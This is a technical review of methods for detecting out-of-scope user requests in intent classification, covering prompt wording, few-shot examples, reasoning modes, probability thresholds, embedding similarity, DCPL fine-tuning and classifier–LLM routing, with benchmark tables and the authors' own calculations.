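| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 86% | 63% | 17% | 25% |
| Eager | 83% | 25% | 68% | 75% | 6% | 12% |

The eager prompt has the higher F1 on the test but the lower F1 in the live system, although the model ranks the requests identically in all four cases. The finding that explicit prompts have a higher F1 therefore applies to tests with many OOD requests. For an assistant that rarely receives such requests, the implicit prompt may be better, unless a false acceptance does far more harm than a false rejection.

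Sali and Toraman found a similar trade-off in prompts that only check one proposed intent. A more sceptical wording raised OOD recall and lowered known-intent F1 on all six of their datasets.

### Describing the fallback option

Designers can also describe the same fallback rule in more than one way. Xie and colleagues tested whether the wording matters for four decision models with about 4 billion parameters each. Every prompt defined all the categories and offered 15 of them as options, plus an option called "Other". One version listed the categories that belonged to "Other", and an equivalent version defined "Other" as everything except the 15 regular options.

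The models often gave different answers to the two versions. When "Other" was correct, more than 10% of decisions changed in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. JevK5, an open decision model, caught similar shares of these CLINC150 requests with the first version (57.3%) and the second (59.1%), but it changed its answer on a third of them. On TREC50, a set of questions sorted into 50 types, Intern-Decision caught 59.4% with the first version and 22.6% with the second. Neither version was better on every dataset.

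The position of the "Other" option also mattered. When it was first in the list, JevK5's recall on CLINC150 was 41 points lower with the "everything except" version than with the other version. When it was eleventh, recall was 35 points higher with the "everything except" version. Averaged over four positions, the difference was only 0.3 points, so a test that uses one fixed position, or reports only an average, could miss the effect of position.

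The prompt defined every category, so these models did not have to recognise anything truly unseen. Their errors came partly from failing to apply the rule. Of the TREC50 requests that belonged in "Other", JevK5 sent only 71.1% there with the first version and 14.8% with the second, even when the prompt included the request's correct category.

Ordinary software can apply the "everything except" rule in place of the model. Xie and colleagues had Intern-Decision choose among all the TREC50 categories, then used a fixed table to map each category to a regular option or to "Other". For 65.8% of requests, this gave the correct result both when the category had its own option and when it belonged to "Other", compared with 21.0% when the model applied the rule itself. A designer who already knows some common unsupported requests could list each as an option and have the software route it to the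 fallback, but this does not help with requests that nobody anticipated.

There is less evidence on whether describing the known intents helps. *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification* (2023) prompted GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, with the name and description of each intent. This prompting did better than a classifier trained on a few examples. The study counted any answer without a listed intent name as an OOD flag, so its OOD recall includes invented labels. Newer results, such as Larson and Leach's test on documents, are mixed. A fair comparison for intents would give one model the same requests and intent list, with and without descriptions, and count both missed unseen intents and known intents wrongly flagged.

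### Examples of the known intents

Sali and Toraman tested GPT-4o with no examples and with up to ten or 45 examples per known intent. The table gives its scores as percentages, with OOD precision calculated from recall and F1.

| Dataset | Known-intent F1, no examples | Known-intent F1, ten | OOD recall, no examples | OOD recall, ten | OOD recall, 45 | OOD precision, no examples | OOD precision, ten |
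|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77.2 | 90.6 | 66.0 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 78 | 92 |
| CLINC150 | 88.5 | 94.8 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 85.6 | 86 | 94 |
| DSTC Finance | 85.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 89 | 96 |
| In-house banking | 72.9 | 90.0 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 71 | 90 |
| In-house insurance | 77.7 | 91.1 | 80.7 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 80 | 93 |
| In-house telecommunications | 82.6 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 90 | 84 |

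Ten examples raised known-intent F1 by 6 to 17 points on five of the six datasets. OOD recall rose clearly only on CLINC150 and fell by 10 points or more on BANKING77 and the insurance data. On BANKING77, a designer who measured only known-intent F1 would see the improvement but miss the drop in OOD recall.

On BANKING77, the examples made GPT-4o better at telling known requests from unseen ones and less likely to flag requests as unseen. Its false rejection rate fell from about 18% to below 5%, and its separation rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. On CLINC150, separation rose from about 2.1 to 2.8, enough to reduce both kinds of error. Examples show how people phrase each intent, so the model recognises more known requests. They may also make a closely related unseen request look familiar, which would explain why recall fared worse on BANKING77, where every intent concerns banking.

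Telecommunications was the exception, because both known-intent F1 and OOD recall fell. A shortage of examples alone does not explain this, because the insurance data has equally few and its known-intent F1 rose by 13 points. Some of the examples may be poor or may fit more than one intent.

Raising the limit from ten examples per intent to 45 made little difference. On CLINC150, each prompt grew from 750 example requests to 3,375, but known-intent F1 rose by less than a point and OOD recall fell by 1.5 points.

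Weaker models gained more from the few-shot prompt. The next table shows OOD recall (%) with no examples and with ten. GPT-4o's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 81.3, 87.1 | 54.8, 86.4 | 55.5, 56.8 |
| DSTC Finance | 93.6, 92.7 | 52.2, 95.7 | 73.1, 85.2 |
| In-house insurance | 79.5, 70.7 | 48.9, 63.9 | 45.6, 55.6 |

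Gemini's OOD recall on DSTC Finance rose by 43 points while its OOD precision stayed at about 94%, so the model was not simply flagging more messages indiscriminately. By contrast, GPT-3.5's OOD recall fell when it was given a list of 40 intents with five examples each instead of one.

The examples may not be the only cause of the changes in results, because Sali and Toraman changed the instructions too. In the zero-shot prompt, they told the model to choose an intent if the request "aligns with" it. In the few-shot prompt, they told it to use the fallback if the request "does not clearly match" any tool. They also added nine made-up requests with correct answers, and the correct answer for five was the fallback. One of these asked to cancel an account when the closest tool cancelled credit cards. Both changes should encourage a model to flag more requests, and they may account for much of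 Gemini's gain. If so, GPT-4o's lower recall on BANKING77 is even more surprising. Separating the causes would require a run with the new instructions and no examples of the known intents.

### Listing only the nearest intents

As described earlier, cutting GPT-4o's list to the five intents most similar to the request lowered its OOD recall when the prompt had no examples and raised it when the prompt had ten. With up to 45 examples, recall also rose on all six datasets, by between half a point and 11 points. Sali and Toraman chose the five by using an OpenAI model to turn the request and every tool into vectors, then keeping the tools whose vectors pointed in the directions closest to the request's.

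Some of the gain from adding examples again comes from a change of threshold. On the insurance data, ten examples raised recall from 70.7% to 82.7%, but known-intent F1 fell from 91.1% to 87.0% and the false rejection rate rose from about 5% to 10%. Separation stayed at about 2.2. On CLINC150, recall and false rejections also rose while separation stayed about the same. On BANKING77, there was a small but real improvement, as recall rose by 3.7 points while known-intent F1 and OOD precision hardly changed.

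The shorter prompt costs less to run, so it can be worthwhile even when the model performs no better, but it saves little if the prompt contains no examples. The 2023 study of GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL also reports that filtering the intents raised out-of-scope recall on one of its internal datasets.

### Examples of unseen requests

Wang and colleagues consider adding OOD requests to the prompt to show the model what to reject, but point out that a designer cannot easily estimate how many unseen intents there are or collect requests that cover them well. Grote and colleagues are concerned that the model might treat "unknown" as one more class, defined by the examples it sees. If those examples were five requests about recipes and football, the model might not flag a request for an unsupported loan as unknown.

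Their experiment gives this worry some support. In half of the prompts, they added five random requests whose intents were not among the known ones. With the explicit question, these examples raised precision and lowered recall and F1 in nearly every pairing, as they would if they narrowed the model's idea of an outlier. The explicit question lost its only advantage, because its recall fell to about the level of the implicit prompt's and its precision was still lower. With the implicit prompt, the examples slightly improved precision, recall and F1.

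The paper contradicts itself on whether OOD examples help. One sentence in its results says the explicit prompt without them had the highest recall and F1, and another says adding them improved both. The published test statistics agree with the first.

Grote and colleagues picked the unseen examples at random, so the result may not hold for more carefully chosen ones. They suggest choosing examples that resemble the incoming request. Near-OOD examples could mark the edge of a known intent more precisely than random ones, as the account-cancellation example in Sali and Toraman's prompt does. A designer could take them from requests the deployed system has flagged, once a person has removed the false rejections. A useful test would include some unseen intents in the prompt, leave others out, and measure recall separately on each group. If recall rises only on the included intents, the examples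 have defined a narrow class rather than unseen intents in general.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them check whether a plausible intent really fits. The cleanest test is in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, which ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B on CLINC150 with its reasoning mode on and off. The model chose from all 150 intents and an out-of-scope option, and could generate up to 8,192 tokens before answering. With reasoning off, the researchers took answers both from the model's written reply and from the option it gave the highest probability.

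| Mode | OOD requests flagged, of 200 | Known requests flagged, of 600 | OOD recall | False rejection rate | Separation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, written reply | 176 | 25 | 88.0% | 4.2% | 2.9 |
| No reasoning, most probable option | 172 | 24 | 86.0% | 4.0% | 2.8 |
| Reasoning | 133 | 4 | 66.5% | 0.7% | 2.9 |

Reasoning made the model flag fewer requests, both known and unseen, and left its separation between the two about the same. The reasoning run had only four false rejections, so the true separation could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 3.3, and a modest gain or loss remains possible. Accuracy on known requests was 92.5% with reasoning and 88.5% when the software took the most probable option. The drop in false rejections matches most of that four-point gain.

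If both kinds of error do equal harm, the model without reasoning makes fewer errors in total once more than about 14% of requests are OOD. Reasoning also costs much more, at about $0.62 per thousand decisions on the same study's workflow benchmark, compared with $0.06 to $0.07 without it.

Castillo-López and colleagues found the opposite effect on recall when they compared different models. They gave the same zero-shot prompt to Llama 3 70B and to DeepSeek-R1 70B, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger reasoning model. On the hospital robot's conversations, OOD F1 was 6.3% for Llama and 35.9% for DeepSeek. The scores imply that Llama caught one of the 27 OOD requests and wrongly flagged four of the 133 known ones, while DeepSeek caught seven and wrongly flagged five. On the television dialogues, Llama's OOD F1 was 11.6% and DeepSeek's was 35.1%.

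DeepSeek's extra training may have changed much more than its use of reasoning, and six additional requests are not many. Mixtral, which has no reasoning mode, scored higher than DeepSeek on the television dialogues, at 38.7%. The Qwen result is better evidence of the effect of reasoning because the model was the same in both modes.

Reasoning instructions in a prompt are a weaker version of the same idea, and the little evidence on them is also discouraging. Asking Llama 2 for its reasons lowered OOD recall by seven points and slightly reduced separation. Grote and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt and asked for the reasoning before the label, so their results do not show whether either instruction helped.

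## Do a model's probabilities and internal representations reveal unseen intents?

Rewording a prompt often changes how readily a model answers "none of these" without making it better at telling known intents from unseen ones. A model that assigns an OOD request to a listed intent may therefore still produce some sign that the match is poor. That sign could be the probability it gives the chosen intent or the internal vector it computes from the request. Both contain a good deal of information about unseen intents, but a designer needs a threshold to turn either into a decision, and often has no OOD requests to set it with.

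### A good ranking with a loose threshold

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, by Rafe and Das, tested whether the top probability reveals OOD requests in CLINC150. They gave the decision model Jev and several open models 600 requests with known intents and 200 OOD requests. The models had to choose among the 150 intents, with no "none of these" option, so every answer to an OOD request was wrong and only a low probability could indicate that.

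Jev's top probability had an AUROC of 0.921. Rafe and Das then set a threshold as a company without OOD examples might. They used held-out requests to find the threshold that accepted the most known requests while keeping wrong labels to about 5% of those accepted. Jev accepted 92% of known requests and mislabelled 4.7% of them, but it also accepted 31.0% of the OOD requests.

Other models with almost the same AUROC accepted very different shares. In the table, Kev-9B, Nimble-9B and decider-2b are open decision models, and the last two rows are language models.

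| Model | Accuracy on known requests, no threshold | AUROC | Known requests accepted | OOD requests accepted | OOD requests accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.3% | 0.921 | 92% | 31.0% | 28% |
| Kev-9B | 85.0% | 0.933 | 61% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Nimble-9B | 86.0% | 0.923 | 66% | 3.0% | 5% |
| decider-2b | 86.0% | 0.885 | 77% | 15.5% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.2% | 0.932 | 87% | 16.5% | 16% |
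| Gemma-4-31B | 94.2% | 0.925 | 95% | 33.0% | 35% |

The last column shows what to expect under the same bell-curve assumption as the separation scores for prompts. If a is the share of known requests that the system accepts, then

share of OOD requests accepted = Φ(z(a) − √2 × z(AUROC))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is its inverse. For Jev, the centres of the two curves are √2 × 1.41, or 2.0, standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepts 92% of known requests lies 1.41 standard deviations from the known centre, which leaves 28% of OOD requests on the accepted side.

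The calculated figures are within about three points of the measured ones. So Jev's 31% is roughly what an AUROC of 0.92 implies at that threshold, and most of the difference between the models comes from their different thresholds. Kev-9B accepted almost no OOD requests, but it also rejected 39% of the known ones. By the same formula, cutting Jev's false acceptances to 5% would require rejecting about 36% of known requests.

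The threshold was loose because Rafe and Das set it using only errors on known requests. Jev labelled 91.3% of those correctly, so it had to reject only a few doubtful ones to reach the 5% target. Kev-9B made more mistakes and needed a much stricter threshold, which happened to catch nearly every OOD request. Under this rule, a model can accept more unseen requests as it becomes more accurate on known ones. A model that labelled 95% of known requests correctly would need no threshold and would accept every OOD request.

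The individual figures are uncertain because a small shift in a threshold can change the result a lot. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is 14% to 50% for Jev and 8% to 82% for Gemma.

A loose threshold matters more when more of the traffic is OOD. At Jev's rates, about 12% of accepted requests go to the wrong intent when 20% of requests are OOD, compared with about 5.4%, barely above the target, when 2% are.

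Better calibration on known requests would not fix this. A calibrated model is right, for example, on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. Jev's average calibration error on the known requests was only about three points. But with no "none" option on the list, a high probability means that an intent is the most likely of those listed, not that the request probably matches one of them.

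Rafe and Das also tried a stricter method of choosing a threshold, which guarantees with 90% confidence that the error rate on accepted requests is at most 5%. With this threshold, Jev accepted only 52.8% of known requests. The guarantee does not cover OOD requests, although the bell-curve formula suggests that the threshold would accept only about 3% of them.

### How software reads the probabilities

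A language model can state its probabilities in a written reply, or software can read the probability that the model assigns to each option's code. With Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC for detecting unseen intents was 0.932 using the code probabilities and 0.649 using the written replies. In 160 of its 600 replies to known requests, the model wrote the option's description after its code. The software could not match these replies to an option and gave every option the same probability, so confident answers looked like guesses.

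Probabilities read from the codes can also cluster near 1. Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen intent a probability of at least 0.999 on 96% of the known requests. The probabilities could still be used to rank requests, with an AUROC of 0.902, but the threshold rule accepted 65.5% of OOD requests, compared with 33.0% when Gemma stated its probabilities. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, which would erase differences this small.

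### Adding a "none of these" option

Rafe and Das then repeated the test with an out-of-scope option on the list. Jev chose it for 58.5% of OOD requests and 0.3% of known ones. With a threshold set by the same rule as before, false acceptances fell to 19.5%, while Jev still accepted 92.5% of known requests. The option therefore removed more than a third of the false acceptances while rejecting almost no additional known requests. The threshold was still useful, since it caught about 44 of the 83 OOD requests that Jev had assigned to a listed intent.

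The same combination cut false acceptances from 33.0% to 17.0% for Gemma-4-31B and from 16.5% to 3.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. Decider-2b and three other open decision models chose the option for at most 16.5% of OOD requests.

Jev's recall of 58.5% is 19 points below what Deußer and colleagues found for the same version on the same dataset. Rafe and Das suggest that the wording of the option and the share of OOD requests in each test may explain the difference. The wording seems the more likely explanation, because recall does not depend on how many known requests a test contains.

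On Laskar and colleagues' contact-centre requests, Jev was right 78.7% of the time overall, and 97.1% of the time when its answer had a probability of at least 0.9. A company that accepted only these confident answers would therefore avoid most of Jev's errors, but 14 would remain. Of those, 12 were false acceptances, in which Jev assigned an intent to a request that had none.

Those figures also suggest that Jev's recall on this data was low, at 21.5%, largely because no probability threshold was applied. Jev assigned a listed intent to 113 of the 144 OOD requests, but gave only 12 of those answers a probability of 0.9 or more. Flagging every answer below 0.9 would raise OOD recall to about 92%, but the published percentages imply that it would also wrongly flag between 22% and 30% of known requests. Under the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, the same as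 on CLINC150. Jev may therefore separate known from OOD requests about equally well on both datasets, despite the large difference in recall without a threshold.

A system can also reject an input when the probability of "none of these" passes a threshold, even if another option has a higher probability. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested this with short sums. Jev was given a list of possible results and a "None" option. It was 99% accurate when the correct result was on the list, but it chose "None" for only 7% of the lists without it. The probability of "None" was still informative. A threshold chosen on separate problems raised correct rejections to 79% and lowered accuracy on lists with the correct result only from 99% to 97%. This required no further calls to the model.

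When Jev answered a yes-or-no question about each candidate instead of choosing from a list, it rejected every candidate in 99% of the lists without a correct result. So Jev could usually recognise wrong results, and its failure to choose "None" came mostly from how it chose from a list. The result may differ for intents, because a request can partly fit several intents, while a sum has only one correct result.

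### Reusing a threshold on another task

Setting one threshold for every assistant would be convenient. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* tested whether Jev and Laya can reuse a threshold across tasks such as classifying news articles and encyclopedia entries. Each text appeared in two versions, one with the correct label among two options and one with a wrong label in its place. Both versions included "none" as an option, and the threshold applied to its probability. The researchers used 80 such pairs from one task to choose the threshold that caught the most missing labels while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of texts whose label was present.

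Thresholds set on one task often failed on others. For both models, six of the 12 transfers led to more than 5% false rejections. Jev's threshold from the encyclopedia entries, 0.06, caught 92.2% of missing labels on social media posts labelled by emotion, but it rejected 69.3% of posts whose correct label was listed. Jev's threshold from the emotion task was 1.00, which no probability can exceed, so it flagged nothing on any task. Setting a new threshold with 80 pairs of news articles restored detection on the news task to 82.5%, with 3.3% false rejections.

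Even a threshold tuned on the right task works well only if the model's scores separate inputs whose label is missing from those whose label is present. With 13 types of encyclopedia entry, Jev's "none" probability had an AUROC of 0.987, and a tuned threshold raised detection of missing labels from 82.4% to 98.8%, with 3.6% false rejections. With five emotions, the tuned threshold detected only 25.3% of missing labels and rejected 7.8% of posts whose label was present.

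Calibration can also depend on the number of options. Kev-9B's developers built in a temperature that divides the logits before softmax, making the probabilities less extreme. Rafe and Das found that with 150 intents, this temperature raised the average calibration error from 5 points to 38. They think the developers had tuned it on questions with few options. This is another reason to repeat the OOD test whenever the list of intents grows.

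The default threshold of 0.5 for yes-or-no questions is no safer. Deußer and colleagues used it for Jev on a small test of prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model's instructions. Jev raised no false alarms but caught only half of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.982, so it ranked the texts almost perfectly and missed attacks only because of the threshold.

### Comparing a request with examples of the chosen intent

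Instead of probabilities, Arora and colleagues used the vectors inside Mistral 7B. They stored a vector for every training request, taken from the last token of the prompt. When a new request arrives, the method has two steps:

1. The model chooses one of the known intents. The prompt offers no "none of these" option.
2. The system computes the new request's vector and its cosine similarity to the vector of each training request for the chosen intent. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the average similarity is too low, the system flags the request.

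The model therefore never has to decide that nothing fits. The second step involves only one intent, however long the list is, and adds about 300 milliseconds on an older graphics card. The table compares the two-step method with ordinary prompting of the same model on the HINT3 datasets. Each cell gives the score for ordinary prompting first.

| Dataset | Known-intent accuracy | OOD recall | Overall accuracy |
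|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 84.2%, 76.7% | 46.5%, 71.5% | 70.5%, 74.8% |
| Curekart | 86.3%, 73.6% | 37.6%, 78.2% | 60.1%, 76.1% |
| Powerplay11 | 68.9%, 41.1% | 20.5%, 95.0% | 35.7%, 78.0% |

OOD recall rose by 25 to 75 points. On all three datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model detected more OOD requests than the much larger Mistral Large did with ordinary prompting. But known-intent accuracy fell by 8 to 28 points, and on Powerplay11 the system answered fewer than half of the known requests correctly.

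Overall accuracy on Powerplay11 more than doubled mainly because 72% of its test requests are OOD. Flagging every request as OOD would score 72%. If every error counts equally, the two-step method beats ordinary prompting only when more than about 23% of requests are OOD on SOFMattress, 24% on Curekart and 27% on Powerplay11. With 2% OOD traffic and the same rates, the two-step method would answer 42% of Powerplay11 requests correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary prompting.

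A stricter threshold explains part of the change, but the vectors probably improved separation too. Even if all of the two-step method's errors on Powerplay11's known requests were false rejections, its separation would be about 1.4. Ordinary prompting could match that only if it wrongly flagged at most about 1% of known requests, which is unlikely for a model that labelled just 69% of them correctly.

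Arora and colleagues do not explain how they chose the threshold, which is important because HINT3 has no OOD requests for tuning. They point out that a designer can set it to limit the loss of known-intent accuracy, though recall then improves less. If the model picks the wrong known intent in the first step, the system compares the request with the wrong examples and may flag it. This could help, since a fallback is often better than a wrong answer, and flagging lowers known-intent accuracy only when the first answer was right.

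### Vectors from LLaMA models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) compares probabilities and vectors more broadly. It tests LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Two of its four detectors use the model's output, one through the top probability and the other through the energy score. The other two use the vector of the request's last token. One computes the Mahalanobis distance, and the other finds the highest cosine similarity to any example of a known class.

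For far-OOD, they treated film reviews or newsgroup posts as known and took OOD texts from unrelated datasets. For near-OOD, they used only CLINC150's banking or travel domain and hid half of its 15 intents. They first tested the models without training on the task, then fine-tuned the 7B model on the known classes. The table gives AUROC for film reviews and for banking.

| Detector | Far-OOD, untrained 7B | Near-OOD, untrained 7B | Near-OOD, untrained 65B | Near-OOD, fine-tuned 7B |
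|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.991 | 0.896 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Top probability | 0.905 | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.936 |
| Energy | 0.368 | 0.722 | 0.826 | 0.930 |

Both vector methods were nearly perfect on far-OOD texts at every model size, without fine-tuning. Near-OOD requests were harder, and only the largest model did much better than the others. Cosine similarity scored 0.891, 0.903 and 0.910 for the three smaller models and 0.956 for the largest. The smallest model scored slightly higher still after fine-tuning on all the training requests. Fine-tuning helped the top probability and energy methods most, because the model was poor at predicting class names without it.

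That last result means the comparison somewhat understates how well probabilities can work. The prompt contained the request but no list of classes, and the detectors read the probability of the first token of each class name. Qwen3.6-27B's AUROC of 0.932 on all 150 CLINC150 intents suggests that models do much better when the prompt lists the intents, although that test used mostly far-OOD requests.

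Even the best near-OOD rankings accept a fair number of unseen requests. When the cosine similarity threshold was set to accept 95% of known banking requests, it also accepted 58.7% of unseen ones with the 7B model before fine-tuning, 20.0% with the 65B model and 14.7% with the fine-tuned 7B model. In the travel domain, the corresponding figures were 73.8%, 7.6% and 4.9%.

Cosine similarity needs little data. With one example per intent for fine-tuning and one for comparison, it reached an AUROC of 0.905 on banking. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs many more examples, scored 0.5.

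Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine similarity to how LLaMA's vectors are arranged. In RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.999, so nearly all the vectors pointed the same way and the angles between them revealed little. In LLaMA-7B, the average was 0.47. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 0.793 with cosine similarity on banking, and it often confused questions about bills with questions about a bank balance. But the arrangement cannot be the whole explanation, because an untrained RoBERTa scored 0.998 with cosine similarity when newsgroup posts were the known class, the same as LLaMA-7B.

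Running a model at lower precision, a common way to save memory, can weaken these methods. Storing LLaMA-7B's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the cosine AUROC on film reviews from 0.990 to 0.960, while using 16 bits barely lowered it.

### Fine-tuning around intent names

In later work, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B specifically to arrange its vectors by intent. Their method, DCPL, builds one reference vector, or prototype, for each known intent. It places a few trainable vectors in front of the intent's name, feeds the sequence to the model and takes the vector of the last token as the prototype p_i. Training then minimises

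loss = matching loss + 0.2 × diversity loss

The matching loss moves each request's vector towards the prototype of its own intent and away from the others. It has the same form as the contrastive loss for trained classifiers, with prototypes in place of other requests. The diversity loss is

(1/K²) × sum over i ≠ j of cos(p_i, p_j)²

where K is the number of known intents. It is smallest when all the prototypes are at right angles to one another. After training, the system scores a new request by its highest cosine similarity to any known example, as before.

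The table compares DCPL with two ordinary fine-tuning methods on the banking domain. In generative fine-tuning, the model learns to write the intent's name. In discriminative fine-tuning, a classifier head replaces the part of the model that predicts words. The last column shows the share of OOD requests the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones.

| Examples per intent | Fine-tuning | Known-intent accuracy | AUROC | OOD requests accepted |
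|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Generative | 88.2% | 0.962 | 25.5% |
| 5 | Discriminative | 91.9% | 0.924 | 39.0% |
| 5 | DCPL | 96.4% | 0.970 | 21.5% |
| All | Generative | 97.3% | 0.964 | 14.7% |
| All | Discriminative | 98.8% | 0.964 | 19.7% |
| All | DCPL | 98.3% | 0.971 | 14.1% |

DCPL most clearly helps with sorting known requests when examples are scarce. Its advantage in detecting unseen ones is small and nearly disappears with all the training data. The diversity loss does seem to matter, since the five-example version accepted 32.4% of OOD requests without it and 21.5% with it.

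The same group had earlier concluded that generative fine-tuning is better for OOD detection than discriminative fine-tuning. In these results, that holds with five examples per intent but not with all the travel data, where discriminative fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.978 for generative and 0.994 for DCPL. The DCPL experiments used only LLaMA-7B, on two domains with seven or eight known intents each, so DCPL's value for a system with dozens of similar intents is unknown.

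*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) scores a text by comparing its probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. Fine-tuning on known requests should raise the probability of similar requests more than that of others. The comparison should also cancel out the effect of rare wording, which would make a familiar request look unusual if the score used only one model.

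### Whether vectors add to probabilities

A model's internal vectors may predict unseen intents well and still add little to what its probabilities already show. Li, Ma and Wang (2026, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*) tested this for the related problem of detecting wrong answers. They combined all the information from a model's output into one detector, then added the model's internal vectors. AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

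Choosing an intent is more like answering a multiple-choice question, and a gain of that size would be useful. By the bell-curve formula, raising the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 would cut false acceptances from about 37% to 20% when the system accepts 95% of known requests. But Arora and colleagues compared their two-step method with a prompted answer, not with a threshold on Mistral's own probabilities, so some of their gain might have been possible without the vectors. A fair test would give one model the same intent list and requests, and compare the two scores at the same false rejection rate.

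### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Examples of known intents | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on probabilities | Option probabilities | Enough to set the threshold | None |
| Two-step comparison | Internal vectors | Some for every intent, and more for the threshold | None |
| Cosine similarity, untrained model | Internal vectors | Some for every intent, and more for the threshold | None |
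| Fine-tuning or DCPL, with cosine similarity | Weights | About five or more per intent | One tuned copy per assistant |
| Comparison of text probabilities | Weights of the original and tuned models | The fine-tuning examples | One tuned copy per assistant |

Methods that use a model's internal vectors are not always available. A company that uses a decision model such as Jev through TypeSafe AI's service gets probabilities but cannot see the internal vectors, while open models provide both. Arora and colleagues consider a separate fine-tuned model for each assistant too expensive for a platform that hosts hundreds of them, so their method leaves the model unchanged and stores only vectors.

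None of the methods needs OOD requests to run. A designer can limit false rejections to 5% by setting the threshold on known requests alone, but the false acceptance rate is then unknown and may be as high as Jev's 31%. Rafe and Das therefore recommend either a "none of these" option that the designer has checked for the model in use, or a second threshold set on OOD examples.

Near-OOD examples can come from hiding known intents or from flagged requests in live traffic, but neither source contains the false acceptances that occur in live traffic. To find false acceptances with high probabilities, like the 12 in Laskar and colleagues' data, someone has to read a sample of the requests the system accepted.

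## Does pairing a small classifier with a language model work better?

Trained classifiers sort known requests quickly and accurately, and language models adapt to new lists of intents without training, so several research groups have combined the two. In routing, the classifier handles requests when its confidence is high and passes the rest to the language model. In verification, the classifier proposes one intent for every request, and the language model accepts or rejects it.

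### Do the two kinds of model fail on different requests?

A second model helps most when it gets right what the first gets wrong. Grote and colleagues checked this on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64 by counting how often the majority vote of four language models was right, and how often the majority vote of three classifiers trained on a few examples per intent was right.

| Requests | Both right | Only language models right | Only classifiers right | Both wrong |
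|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known intents | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Unseen intents | 19.4% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 39.4% |

The overlap between the two votes' errors, measured by the phi coefficient, was 0.50 for known intents and 0.14 for unseen ones. Phi is 0 if the votes fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Some of the overlap on known intents may come from wrong or ambiguous labels, which can cause reasonable predictions from any model to be counted as errors.

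On unseen intents, the classifiers caught 38% of requests and the language models 42%. Grote and colleagues did not test a combined system, but one that flagged a request whenever either vote did would have caught 60.6%, and one that required both would have caught 19.4%. The first system would also flag more known requests by mistake, possibly as many as 15.4%, the share on which one of the votes was wrong.

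The case for a hybrid also depends on how good the classifier is. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained text model, on the full training data. It labelled 95.0% of BANKING77's requests correctly, while no general language model exceeded 82.5%. This supports letting a classifier choose the intent when there are plenty of training examples.

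The same type of classifier also detected CLINC150's OOD requests better, with an AUROC of 0.989 for its top probability, compared with 0.932 for the best language model. By the bell-curve formula, a threshold that accepts 95% of known requests would let through about 6% of OOD requests with DeBERTa and 32% with the language model. On a test that is mostly far-OOD, a well-trained classifier may not need to be paired with a language model. Near-OOD requests and small training sets leave more room for pairing to help.

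### Routing by repeated predictions

Arora and colleagues built their router on SetFit, trained with artificial OOD requests, and measured its uncertainty with dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, here 10%, and normally runs only during training. If it stays on afterwards, the same request can get a different label each time it passes through the network. The system works as follows:

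1. SetFit labels the request 5, 10 or 20 times with dropout on.
2. If all the labels agree, the system keeps SetFit's answer.
3. If they disagree, the system sends the request to the language model, which sees all the intents, their descriptions and similar examples.

Under the rule as printed, a prediction counts as uncertain if the number of different labels is above one "or" below half the number of passes, which would send every request to the language model. The "or" should probably be "and", but then requests whose labels vary very widely would stay with the classifier, even though they seem the most uncertain.

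The table gives the average F1 across intents and the average time per request. OADP is the set of forum questions on which every model did badly.

| System | F1, all six datasets | F1 without OADP | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit alone | 0.658 | 0.698 | 0.03 s |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.736 | 0.760 | 2.35 s |
| SetFit and Claude 3 Haiku, 5 passes | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.75 s |
| SetFit and Claude 3 Haiku, 10 passes | 0.696 | 0.737 | 1.01 s |
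| SetFit and Claude 3 Haiku, 20 passes | 0.697 | 0.740 | 1.29 s |
| Mistral Large alone | 0.735 | 0.762 | 3.87 s |
| SetFit and Mistral Large, 20 passes | 0.701 | 0.742 | 1.66 s |

Arora and colleagues say the hybrid scores within about 2% of the language model at about half the latency. The gap is two points without OADP but about four with it. These scores cover all intents together, and the paper gives no OOD recall for the hybrid, so it is unclear how many unseen requests the router let through.

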